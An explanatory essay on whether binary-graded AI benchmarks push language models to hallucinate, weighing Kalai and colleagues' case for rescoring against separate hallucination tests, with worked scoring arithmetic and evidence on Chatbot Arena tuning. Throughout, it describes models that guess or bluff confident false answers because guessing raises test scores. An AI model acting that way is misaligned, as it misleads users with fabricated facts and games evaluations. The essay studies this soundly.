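# Changing mainstream AI leaderboards versus adding separate hallucination tests

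## How language models are scored, and why guessing pays

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers, customers and researchers compare models by giving them the same questions and counting the right answers. Most of the well-known tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model therefore gets nothing for answering "I don't know", but can get a point for an invented answer that happens to be right.

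Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this way of scoring is one reason models still produce confident falsehoods. In their view, more tests designed to catch falsehoods would not cure the problem, and the scoring of established tests has to change. They repeated the case, with new experiments, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their argument starts from simple arithmetic about tests.

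### The terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. SimpleQA, for example, consists of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in what years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped updating in 2025, ranked open-source models by their average score on six benchmarks. *Headline benchmarks* are the few that developers quote in launch announcements and that rankings rely on. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields, which both OpenAI and Google have featured in reports on their models.

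*Binary grading* gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, is graded this way. A model submits a code change, which either passes the tests or fails. A model that says it could not find the fault gets the same zero as one whose change does not work.

An *abstention* is a response in which the model declines to answer because it is unsure. The plainest form is "I don't know", but a request for more context can also count. A safety refusal, such as declining to explain how to make a poison, does not count, since the model may know the answer. The term also doesn't cover hedged or vague answers, such as "I would guess 1846" or "sometime in autumn". Kalai and his co-authors concede that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained is crude, though less crude than sorting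 them into correct and everything else.

A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement presented as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Such errors begin in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It learns too little about rarely mentioned facts to get them right.

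### Why abstaining never wins under binary grading

The central point of the 2025 preprint, its Observation 1, is that abstaining never has the highest expected score under binary grading, however uncertain the test-taker is about the right answer. An abstention scores 0. The grader accepts at least one answer from a finite list of plausible ones, so their chances of being accepted add up to at least 1 and cannot all be zero. Because an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, an answer with a chance p of being accepted has an expected score of p, which is higher than an abstention's score whenever p is above zero.

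So guessing beats abstaining however little the test-taker knows, though the gain can be small. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, gives the example of a model that has no idea of someone's birthday and guesses "September 10". The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over a thousand such questions, blind guessing would earn about two or three points and produce more than 990 false statements.

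Random guessing earns far more on multiple-choice tests than on open questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) compares four common benchmarks on this point. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, a random pick earns 0.25 of a point on average and an abstention earns 0. On HumanEval, which asks for working computer code, and GSM8K, which asks for the number that solves a school mathematics problem, guessing noticeably raises the score only if the model has some idea of the answer. A guess with a one-in-three chance of being right earns a third of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Strictly, Observation 1 covers random guesses on these benchmarks too, but random code will almost never pass a test, and such a small gain could hardly influence anybody.

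Bluffing can raise a score further when another language model grades the answers, as on several of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed. These graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, so a fluent bluff can be somewhat more likely to be marked correct than to be correct.

The preprint illustrates the consequence with two imaginary models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it always guesses when unsure. Suppose both face 1,000 four-option questions and can answer 600 of them. Model A gets those 600 right, abstains on the rest and scores 60%. Model B guesses blindly on the other 400, gets about 100 of them right and scores 70%. It also gives about 300 wrong answers, which count the same as abstentions.

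Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because some searches are inconclusive and the model must still choose between guessing and abstaining. However, Observation 1 applies only where abstaining earns zero, and some benchmarks include questions for which "I don't know" is the listed right answer. One question in the Bias Benchmark for QA, a test of prejudice, describes two people running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb, but the story doesn't give enough information to tell. More importantly, the observation describes the best policy for a test-taker whose only goal is the highest expected score. Whether developers train their models to be such test-takers is a factual question that no proof can settle.

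### What a penalty for errors changes

Guessing is also an old problem in exams for human students. India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers or have done so, as the American SAT, AP and GRE tests once did. Some exams instead give partial credit for a blank answer, which has the same effect.

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points, where L is the *error penalty*. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

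p − L(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying out gives p + pL > L, or p(1 + L) > L, and so

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*, t. Guessing loses points on average when the answer's chance of being right is below t, and gains points when it is above. The penalty that produces a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t). The experiments in *Nature* use four settings, and the last column shows how each affects an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

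| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Expected score of an answer with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The preprint pairs the threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which is a misprint. Its formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues use in *Nature*. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

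With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the ranking of the two imaginary models reverses. Model A keeps its 600 points, while Model B drops to 400 (700 minus 300). A penalty of one third of a point would tie them at 600, because a blind guess among four options would then gain nothing on average. Any higher penalty makes blind guessing lower a model's score on average. It does not stop informed guessing, and it shouldn't. A model that can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of being right, so with a penalty of one third, answering raises its score on average.

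Giving credit for abstentions works as well as penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, answering earns p on average, so the model should answer when p is above t, as before. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so the two schemes always rank models in the same order. In *Nature*, the authors prefer the credit version because they think people grasp it faster. For example, if a blank earns 75% of a mark, one should answer only when more than 75% sure.

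None of this mathematics is new. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), an independent study of the same scoring rule, traces the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a recognition system should classify an input and when it should reject it. Moon also explains that a model can benefit from the rule only if it has a usable estimate of its own chance of being right and acts on that estimate. Penalizing wrong answers rewards caution but does not give the model this estimate.

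The formula also doesn't determine how large the penalty L should be. That depends on how much harm an error does, and a made-up expansion of an acronym matters less than a made-up weight limit for a lift. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer best, no answer second and a wrong answer worst. This ranking rules out a penalty of zero but allows any positive one.

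### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrated the problem with the SimpleQA results of two of its own models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini (a small version of GPT-5). Plain accuracy was not intended to be SimpleQA's headline figure. The first three rows below are OpenAI's numbers, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
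| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than the other model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a point for each wrong answer puts it 47 points behind.

A penalty of a full point per error is much more than is needed to reverse the two models' ranking. Per hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than its rival and got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. It therefore stays ahead only if the penalty is below about 0.04 points per error, which amounts to saying that an answer with a 4% chance of being right is worth giving. Hardly anyone who thinks an error is worse than a blank would set the threshold that low, so although people disagree about how large L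 should be, their disagreement doesn't affect which of these two models ranks higher.

Both scores are negative at a penalty of 1, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat both with a score of 0. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right about 46% of the time (22 out of 48), a little short of the 50% needed to break even at this penalty; o4-mini was right about 24% of the time. An error penalty on a hard benchmark can thus put a useless model at the top of the table. The formula is still sound, because abstaining was the better policy on those questions at that penalty. But the penalised score alone would not show that one of the three systems never answered, so the separate shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers are still necessary.

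The researchers ran the comparison again for the *Nature* article, where they call the newer model GPT-5-mini. The pattern held, with a wider gap in accuracy. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini goes from leading by 4.6 points to trailing by more than 51. The break-even penalty is about 0.08, which is double the earlier figure but still tiny.

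The penalties were applied after the models answered, and either model might have answered differently had it been told about them. A single accuracy figure also cannot separate how much a model knows from how readily it guesses, so GPT-5-mini might have scored lower because it knew less. But when the researchers told both models to guess whenever unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than the other model, which suggests that it had ranked lower under standard scoring because it abstained.

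## The claim that extra hallucination tests are not enough

If ordinary benchmarks pay models to guess, the obvious remedy is to add benchmarks that punish false statements. Researchers have already published a good number of them. Kalai and his co-authors do not set out in numbered steps why more of them would not be enough, but their argument comes to this:

1. Most headline benchmarks use binary grading.
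2. Developers decide which models and training methods to keep largely by looking at scores on those benchmarks.
3. A model that abstains when unsure gets lower scores on them than the same model would get by guessing.
4. Hallucination tests are few, and developers and leaderboard operators give them little weight.
5. So a model that abstains when unsure loses more on the headline benchmarks than it gains on a hallucination test, even if that test is perfect.

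The mathematical part of the argument is that abstaining lowers a model's expected score, which follows from Observation 1. The proof does not establish by how much.

The other premises are about what people do. A benchmark's published scoring rules show how it treats abstentions, and Kalai and colleagues checked the rules of ten benchmarks. They state in *Nature* that scores guide developers' choice of data, architectures and algorithms, but they cite no evidence for this at that point. To show that hallucination tests are neglected, they rely on a yearly report from Stanford University.

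Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without numbers. The premises describe many losses and one gain, but whether the losses outweigh the gain depends on how much accuracy the model gives up and how much each test counts, and the argument includes neither figure. The low weight of hallucination tests is also a choice, and a leaderboard operator could double that weight without changing any other benchmark. The argument therefore supports changing how the mainstream rankings work, and rescoring the old benchmarks is one way to do that.

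### How strongly the authors put it

The boldest wording is in the abstract of the OpenAI preprint. There the authors write that the "epidemic" of penalizing uncertain answers "can only be addressed" by changing how existing benchmarks score, rather than by introducing more hallucination tests. Read literally, this is almost true by definition. If the complaint is that existing benchmarks penalize uncertainty, new benchmarks leave the complaint standing. (Even so, "only" goes too far, because a leaderboard could simply drop the offending benchmarks.)

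Most readers will take the sentence to be about hallucination itself, which is a much bolder claim. Kalai and colleagues' own evidence counts against it. In its post about the preprint, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, and a small version of GPT-5 declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions. OpenAI built and released these models while the headline benchmarks still used binary grading. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Rescoring may be necessary for further progress, but developers have evidently made some progress without it.

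The body of the preprint is more careful. The introduction says that "a small fraction" of hallucination tests won't suffice, which leaves open whether a large fraction would. Later passages say only that additional tests "may not suffice", and that even an ideal test combined with an ideal training method "may still be drowned out". A reader could accept all of this and still expect a heavily weighted hallucination test to work.

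The authors made still stronger claims to a wider audience. OpenAI wrote in its post that a good hallucination test has little effect against "hundreds" of accuracy-based ones, and that all of the primary metrics need reworking. The paper's survey covers only ten benchmarks. Santosh Vempala, the one author from outside OpenAI, told an audience in December 2025 that errors and "I don't know" get the same penalty "in all of them", but the paper's table includes an exception.

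The word "only" does not appear in the *Nature* abstract. Kalai and colleagues now write that an ideal hallucination test "may still be outweighed" by lower scores on most other benchmarks. They "suggest" new versions of existing benchmarks and describe their proposal as one possible modification among others. They are firmer in the introduction, where they write that the ubiquity of rewarding guessing "explains why" the existing hallucination tests have not solved the problem. This is a causal claim about the past, and they do not test it directly. A direct test would require comparing developers who worked under different headline benchmarks, and there are no such developers.

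Both versions say that none of this diminishes existing work on hallucination tests. The OpenAI preprint adds that rescoring the established benchmarks may make hallucination tests more effective. At present, a model that learns to abstain scores higher on the hallucination test but lower on nearly every other benchmark. If the other benchmarks stopped penalizing abstention, even a hallucination test with a small weight could decide between two otherwise equal models. On this view the two remedies support each other, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's use of "rather than" to contrast them.

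The preprint also criticizes most hallucination tests for deducting points for errors without telling the model how many. A cautious model wins if the penalty is high, and one that guesses freely wins if it is low, so no model is best in general unless it is always right, and developers can dispute the result. The criticism is fair, but it gives no reason to prefer rescoring, since the designer of a separate test can state the penalty just as easily.

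### The comparison with "Certainly"

In the preprint's conclusion, the authors explain why they think hallucination differs from other bad habits. Their example of another habit is a chatbot that begins too many replies with "Certainly", for which they cite a 2024 podcast interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They think a single test can fix this habit. A developer counts how many replies open with the word and adjusts the training until the number falls, and the model still solves as many mathematics problems and fixes as much code as before. Since no other score gets worse, even a test that carries little weight is enough.

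Abstaining is different because it lowers scores on other benchmarks. The number of hallucination tests therefore matters less than whether other benchmarks penalize the abstaining that those tests reward.

The argument is strongest for questions with a definite answer that the model does not know. It is weaker for other hallucinations, such as an invented detail in a summary of a news article. Inventing such details does not raise a model's score on exam questions, so a developer can train away the habit without losing points. One good test might be enough for hallucinations of this kind. Training a model to guess when it does not know the answer may also make it careless in summaries and letters, but this does not follow from Observation 1.

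A model can also behave differently on a test than it does elsewhere. GPT-5-mini normally abstained on most SimpleQA questions, but left only 1.5% of them unanswered when Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess. A developer running its own benchmarks could add such an instruction, so that training the model to abstain in ordinary use would not lower its scores. The developer could not do this on a leaderboard where an independent operator writes the prompts.

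### The survey of ten benchmarks

The evidence that most headline benchmarks use binary grading comes from a small survey of ten benchmarks, which appears in both the preprint and the *Nature* article. Kalai and his co-author Edwin Zhang drew the benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Two of these, the Open LLM Leaderboard and the Capabilities leaderboard of Stanford's large testing project HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), combine benchmarks that other people made. HELM Capabilities used five benchmarks and the Open LLM Leaderboard six, with three in common, so together they supplied eight. The other two benchmarks were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which each have their own leaderboard.

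Kalai and colleagues cite the results developers publish as evidence that these are the benchmarks people look at. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, among others. OpenAI had also published results on all three, along with IFEval and MATH.

| Benchmark | Task | Leaderboard | Scoring method | Binary grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
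| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | Yes | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | Yes | None |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | HELM, Open LLM | Program checks each instruction | Yes, combining several binary sub-scores | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | HELM | Match with reference answer* | Yes | None |
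| WildBench | Requests from real users | HELM | Rubric from 1 to 10* | No | Partial |
| BBH | 23 hard tasks from the BIG-bench collection | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | Yes | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Open LLM | Match with reference answer* | Yes | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | Yes | None |
| SWE-bench | Software problems from GitHub | Its own | Code change passes the tests | Yes | None |
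| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | Its own | Multiple choice or match with reference answer* | Yes | None |

\* A language model does the grading.

WildBench is the only exception, and a poor one. Its graders are language models that rate each reply from 1 to 10. The rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicts that "I don't know" would fall in the lower band. If that is right, WildBench discourages abstention even more than binary grading does. A wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know" under binary grading, but could score one to three points higher on WildBench. The paper bases this prediction on the rubric's wording and does not report how the graders score actual abstentions.

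Humanity's Last Exam ranks models by accuracy, so it is not a second exception. Its leaderboard also publishes a calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. In mid-2025 most models had an error above 70%. Kalai and colleagues argue, however, that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly and always claims 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error of zero. The worst possible error goes to a model that claims 0% confidence but is always right, even though it never hallucinates.

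Ten benchmarks are a small sample for a claim about "the vast majority of popular evaluations". If a quarter of all popular benchmarks rewarded abstention, a random draw of ten would still miss every one of them about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power). The draw was also not random, since the researchers making the claim picked the leaderboards. Choosing by prominence is reasonable for a claim about headline benchmarks, but the result then depends on which benchmarks count as headline ones. HELM includes hundreds of tests, and some of them allow "I don't know", such as the bias test on its Safety leaderboard. The researchers examined only the leaderboard that HELM's website lists first, on the ground that cost and attention limit most readers to a short summary. The paper also describes IFEval's grading inconsistently, with a program checking the replies in the table and language models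 grading them in the accompanying text, though an abstention earns nothing either way.

The age of the benchmark selection is a bigger weakness. The authors consulted the leaderboards in June 2025, and three of the ten benchmarks (BBH, MATH and MuSR) come only from the discontinued Open LLM Leaderboard. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that models are improving faster than the tests built to measure them and that doubts about the reliability of benchmarks are growing.

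Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* chapter (2026) lists nine benchmarks, or families of benchmarks, that developers use to report general capability. Four overlap with the survey: the MMLU family, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. All four used binary grading in 2025. A fifth, AIME, is a mathematics competition that Kalai and his co-authors describe as similar to MATH. The survey doesn't cover the remaining four, which are MMMU, ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath and τ²-bench. WildBench isn't on the 2026 list. The premise about binary grading has therefore held up where the two lists overlap, but confirming it for the headline benchmarks of late 2026 would require repeating the survey.

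### Whether hallucination tests have caught on

To support its claim that hallucination tests carry little weight, the OpenAI preprint cites the 2025 AI Index as finding that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says this only about "some benchmarks" from earlier editions, and names HaluEval and TruthfulQA. It then describes newer tests with better prospects, including SimpleQA, a leaderboard by the company Vectara that measures how often models add false information when they summarize news articles, and Google's FACTS Grounding, which checks long answers against a document given to the model. The online summary of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), presents these tests as a response to the failure of the older ones.

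The broader reading has some support in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a shorter version for policymakers. It leaves out the qualification and states that benchmarks of factuality and truthfulness in general have failed to gain widespread adoption. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues cite the full report for a slightly different claim, that hallucination benchmarks "rarely make leaderboards". The claim can only be about general leaderboards, because Vectara's test has its own leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues' own survey is better evidence for it than the AI Index, because none of the ten benchmarks on the four leaderboards they surveyed is a hallucination test.

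SimpleQA did catch on to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues note that the headline figure is often accuracy alone, and cite Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example. A test that separates wrong answers from abstentions can therefore become another binary benchmark when people report only its accuracy.

The 2026 AI Index contains evidence for both sides. Stanford HAI compared the results that developers had reported for seven leading models. Nearly all had results on the usual capability benchmarks, but most entries were empty on a list of safety and responsibility tests that includes SimpleQA. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of those tests. The editors also found that independent evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch and Arena concentrate on reasoning, coding, mathematics and image handling. These findings support the premise. However, the editors add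 that developers run internal tests that they seldom publish in comparable form. An unpublished test can still influence which model a company releases, so the empty entries show that developers disclose little, but are weaker evidence that they care little about what these tests measure.

The editors, however, call factuality the one area of responsible-AI testing that is "maturing". Besides Vectara's leaderboard, they describe AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions in six domains. It adds a point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis also calculates a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that never declines to answer has a rate of 100%, even if most of its answers are correct.

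Across the 26 models in Stanford HAI's chart, the rate ranges from 22% for a version of Grok 4.20 to 94% for gpt-oss-20B, a small model from OpenAI. GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, has a rate of 89%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, has a rate of 26%. All these companies compete on much the same headline benchmarks. The rates should be much closer together if binary grading determined how a model behaves when it does not know the answer.

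## Whether developers optimise for headline scores, and what abstaining costs them

OpenAI predicts that models will keep learning to guess as long as the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. But binary grading can only have this effect if developers act on benchmark scores, and if abstaining loses a model enough points for them to care. Scores could influence what developers do in at least three ways.

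### How a score can change a model

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies typically finish developing a model with several candidate versions that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks. A clear lead on a leaderboard can then decide which version a company releases. If that leaderboard uses binary grading, a candidate that guesses more has an advantage.

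Developers can also use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, long before release. Suppose an engineer tries a technique that makes a model abstain when unsure, and accuracy falls on several benchmarks. The engineer may well drop the technique, even though nobody wanted a model that guesses when unsure.

The most direct way to optimise for scores is reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model attempt many tasks and rewards good attempts. The tasks are often benchmark questions or similar ones, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, the model answers each question several times. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

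Suppose a model attempts a question eight times in training, and one answer is right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". If only the right answer earns a point, the average score is 0.125. The right answer is 0.875 above the average and the other seven are 0.125 below it, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages a wrong answer. If none of the eight is right, they all score zero, which is also the average, and training favours none of them. Binary rewards therefore discourage abstaining only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. However, a model that learns to always answer those questions may also answer questions it knows nothing about.

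Ravikumar cites two findings that suggest models do carry it over. Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on GSM8K, which involves no outside tools, and the models became more likely to call tools that were not available. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested abstention on 20 datasets and found it was 24% worse on average after training for reasoning, though that average comes from only two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues also saw their effect when they switched on reasoning through the prompt, without extra training, so binary rewards cannot be the whole explanation.

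A change in leaderboard scoring would affect some of these routes much more than others. Ravikumar argues that it would influence which model a developer releases, but would influence reinforcement learning only where a benchmark is also used as training data. Even then, the developer sets the reward and need not copy the leaderboard's penalty. Ravikumar doesn't treat the choice of data and methods separately. New scoring would influence that choice to the extent that engineers judge their experiments by the published metric, but they can score their internal tests however they like. The change would not affect a company's decisions about how cautious its finished product should be.

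### Tuning to Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers working towards a public ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two unnamed models' replies to their prompt. The site uses a statistical model to turn these votes into scores much like chess ratings. Singh and colleagues studied data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some developers had entered many unreleased variants and then made public only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten on the main leaderboard.

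Entering many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good, because every score is partly luck. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, picking the best of 20 variants added about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives a gain of 100 points from ten. When they tried this on the real site, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticised.

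In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the size of the effect. It objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores lay within each other's margins of error. LMArena said that any developer may test variants, and promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

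The two sides dispute how much luck inflates the scores, but they agree that developers use Arena results to choose between models. LMArena even counts helping developers find their best model as a benefit of the site. The software developer Simon Willison thought that the operators' first reply on social media had missed the main problem, which is that picking the best of many unpublished scores encourages companies to game the ranking. Public rankings do influence which models companies release, and this matters more for the argument about hallucination than how much the scores are inflated.

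Evidence about training is weaker. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this does not show how real users would vote, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment shows that a developer could tune a model to a ranking in this way, but not that any company did.

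Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, reported LeCun as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sidelined the whole generative AI organisation afterwards.

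Llama 4 is good evidence that developers care about scores, but it complicates the argument that binary grading makes ordinary users' chatbots guess. If a company enters a special version in a ranking and releases another, the ranking shapes a version the public never uses. Binary grading would affect the released chatbot only if it were the same model as the ranked one, or if both came out of the same training.

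Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes rather than by binary grading. Its history shows that developers work towards a prominent ranking. It is reasonable to expect the same with prominent accuracy scores, but this is an inference. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, said on a company podcast that external benchmarks push developers to maximise accuracy even if hallucinations increase. He is closer to the work than most commentators, but this is one person's opinion.

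A small piece of direct evidence comes from work on reducing hallucination. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) stopped training whenever a model's score fell by more than 10% on any of ten general benchmarks, including GPQA, IFEval and BBH, which also appear in the survey by Kalai and his co-authors. Ordinary benchmark scores thus limited how far they would go. They avoided part of the conflict between reducing hallucination and keeping scores up by telling the model to guess on the two knowledge tests among the ten.

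### What abstaining costs

Chen and colleagues' experiment also provides one of the clearest measurements of how much accuracy a model loses when it learns to abstain. They took Qwen3-8B, a small, openly available model that had already finished its normal training, and trained it further with GRPO. For each answer, a program searched a set of web pages collected in advance, and a larger language model checked whether the answer contradicted them. Their *binary retrieval-augmented reward* was 1 if the larger model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

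Despite its name, this reward differs from binary grading by giving "I don't know" the full point, because that reply contradicts nothing. In the earlier example of eight attempts, the right answer and the abstention would each score 1 and the six wrong answers 0, for an average of 0.25. Training would then make the right answer and the abstention more likely and the wrong answers less likely. But a model could earn full marks by never answering, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When they set that penalty too low, the model learned to give very short, uninformative replies.

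When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 27.5% of questions in GPQA. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time on PopQA, up from 22.3% before the training, and 60.9% of the time on GPQA, up from 49.4%.

Chen and colleagues say only that overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, but their other figures show the exact loss. On PopQA the share of right answers fell by 2.4 points, from about 20.4% to 18.0%, while the share of wrong answers fell by 44.4 points, from 71.2% to 26.8%. Only about one in twenty of the questions on which the model newly abstained would have earned it a point. On GPQA it was about one in six, and the share of right answers fell further, by 4.6 points.

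In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues measured how many right answers four much larger commercial models lost by abstaining, without retraining them. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table combines both experiments. The shares of wrong answers on SimpleQA are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so they may be off by a point. The last column divides the right answers lost by the wrong answers avoided. Abstaining raises a model's score when the penalty for an error is greater than this ratio.

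| Model and test | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SimpleQA | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4, SimpleQA | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SimpleQA | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.3 |

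A penalty of about half a point would have made abstaining worthwhile in all six cases. Without a penalty, abstaining lowered scores by 2 to 13 points, which can matter a great deal when models score similarly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were tied at 49% on SimpleQA, and if only one of them had adopted the consistency check, it would have fallen at least 7 points behind the other. Gemini 3 Pro could have adopted it and kept its lead.

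Abstaining barely lowers an average over many benchmarks. When Qwen3-8B was told to guess on PopQA and GPQA, its average on Chen and colleagues' ten tests was 61.6 before the extra training and 62.2 afterwards. When it could abstain on those two tests, the averages were 61.7 before and 61.5 after. The extra training changed little on the other eight tests, which cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and instruction-following. A leaderboard made up mostly of factual questions would show a much bigger drop.

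The training also did not reduce the share of questions the model could answer correctly. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every question, it got 20.6% right on PopQA, against 20.2% before the training, and 48.8% on GPQA, against 48.2%. Kalai and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy when they told their four models that only correct answers would earn credit. So abstaining lowers a developer's scores mainly on tests where the model is not told to guess and gets no credit for abstaining.

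It is unclear how well the Qwen3-8B figures carry over to the largest models. A model that knows only a fifth of the answers can abstain on many questions it would almost certainly get wrong, and lose few correct answers. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern on PopQA, where wrong answers fell from 82.2% to 46.6%, but its accuracy on GPQA fell from 44.2% to 42.6% even when it had to answer.

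### Whether users want confident answers

Leaderboards may not be the main reason that models guess. Wei Xing argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that users and the economics of chatbots reward confident answers. People usually want an answer, and a company whose chatbot often declines to give one may lose them to a rival. Caution can also be expensive, since the consistency check in *Nature* requires three calls to the model for each question instead of one. If commercial pressure is the main reason, companies would keep their models guessing even if every leaderboard penalized errors.

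There is little data on what users prefer. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reviewed 500 votes from Chatbot Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, voters chose a reply that invented something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. However, the company has a commercial interest in showing that free public voting is flawed, and its disagreement with a vote does not necessarily mean that the winning reply contained a factual error. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards of this kind measure how persuasive typical users find the replies, but it bases this on the distortions that Singh and colleagues documented, not on a new study of voters.

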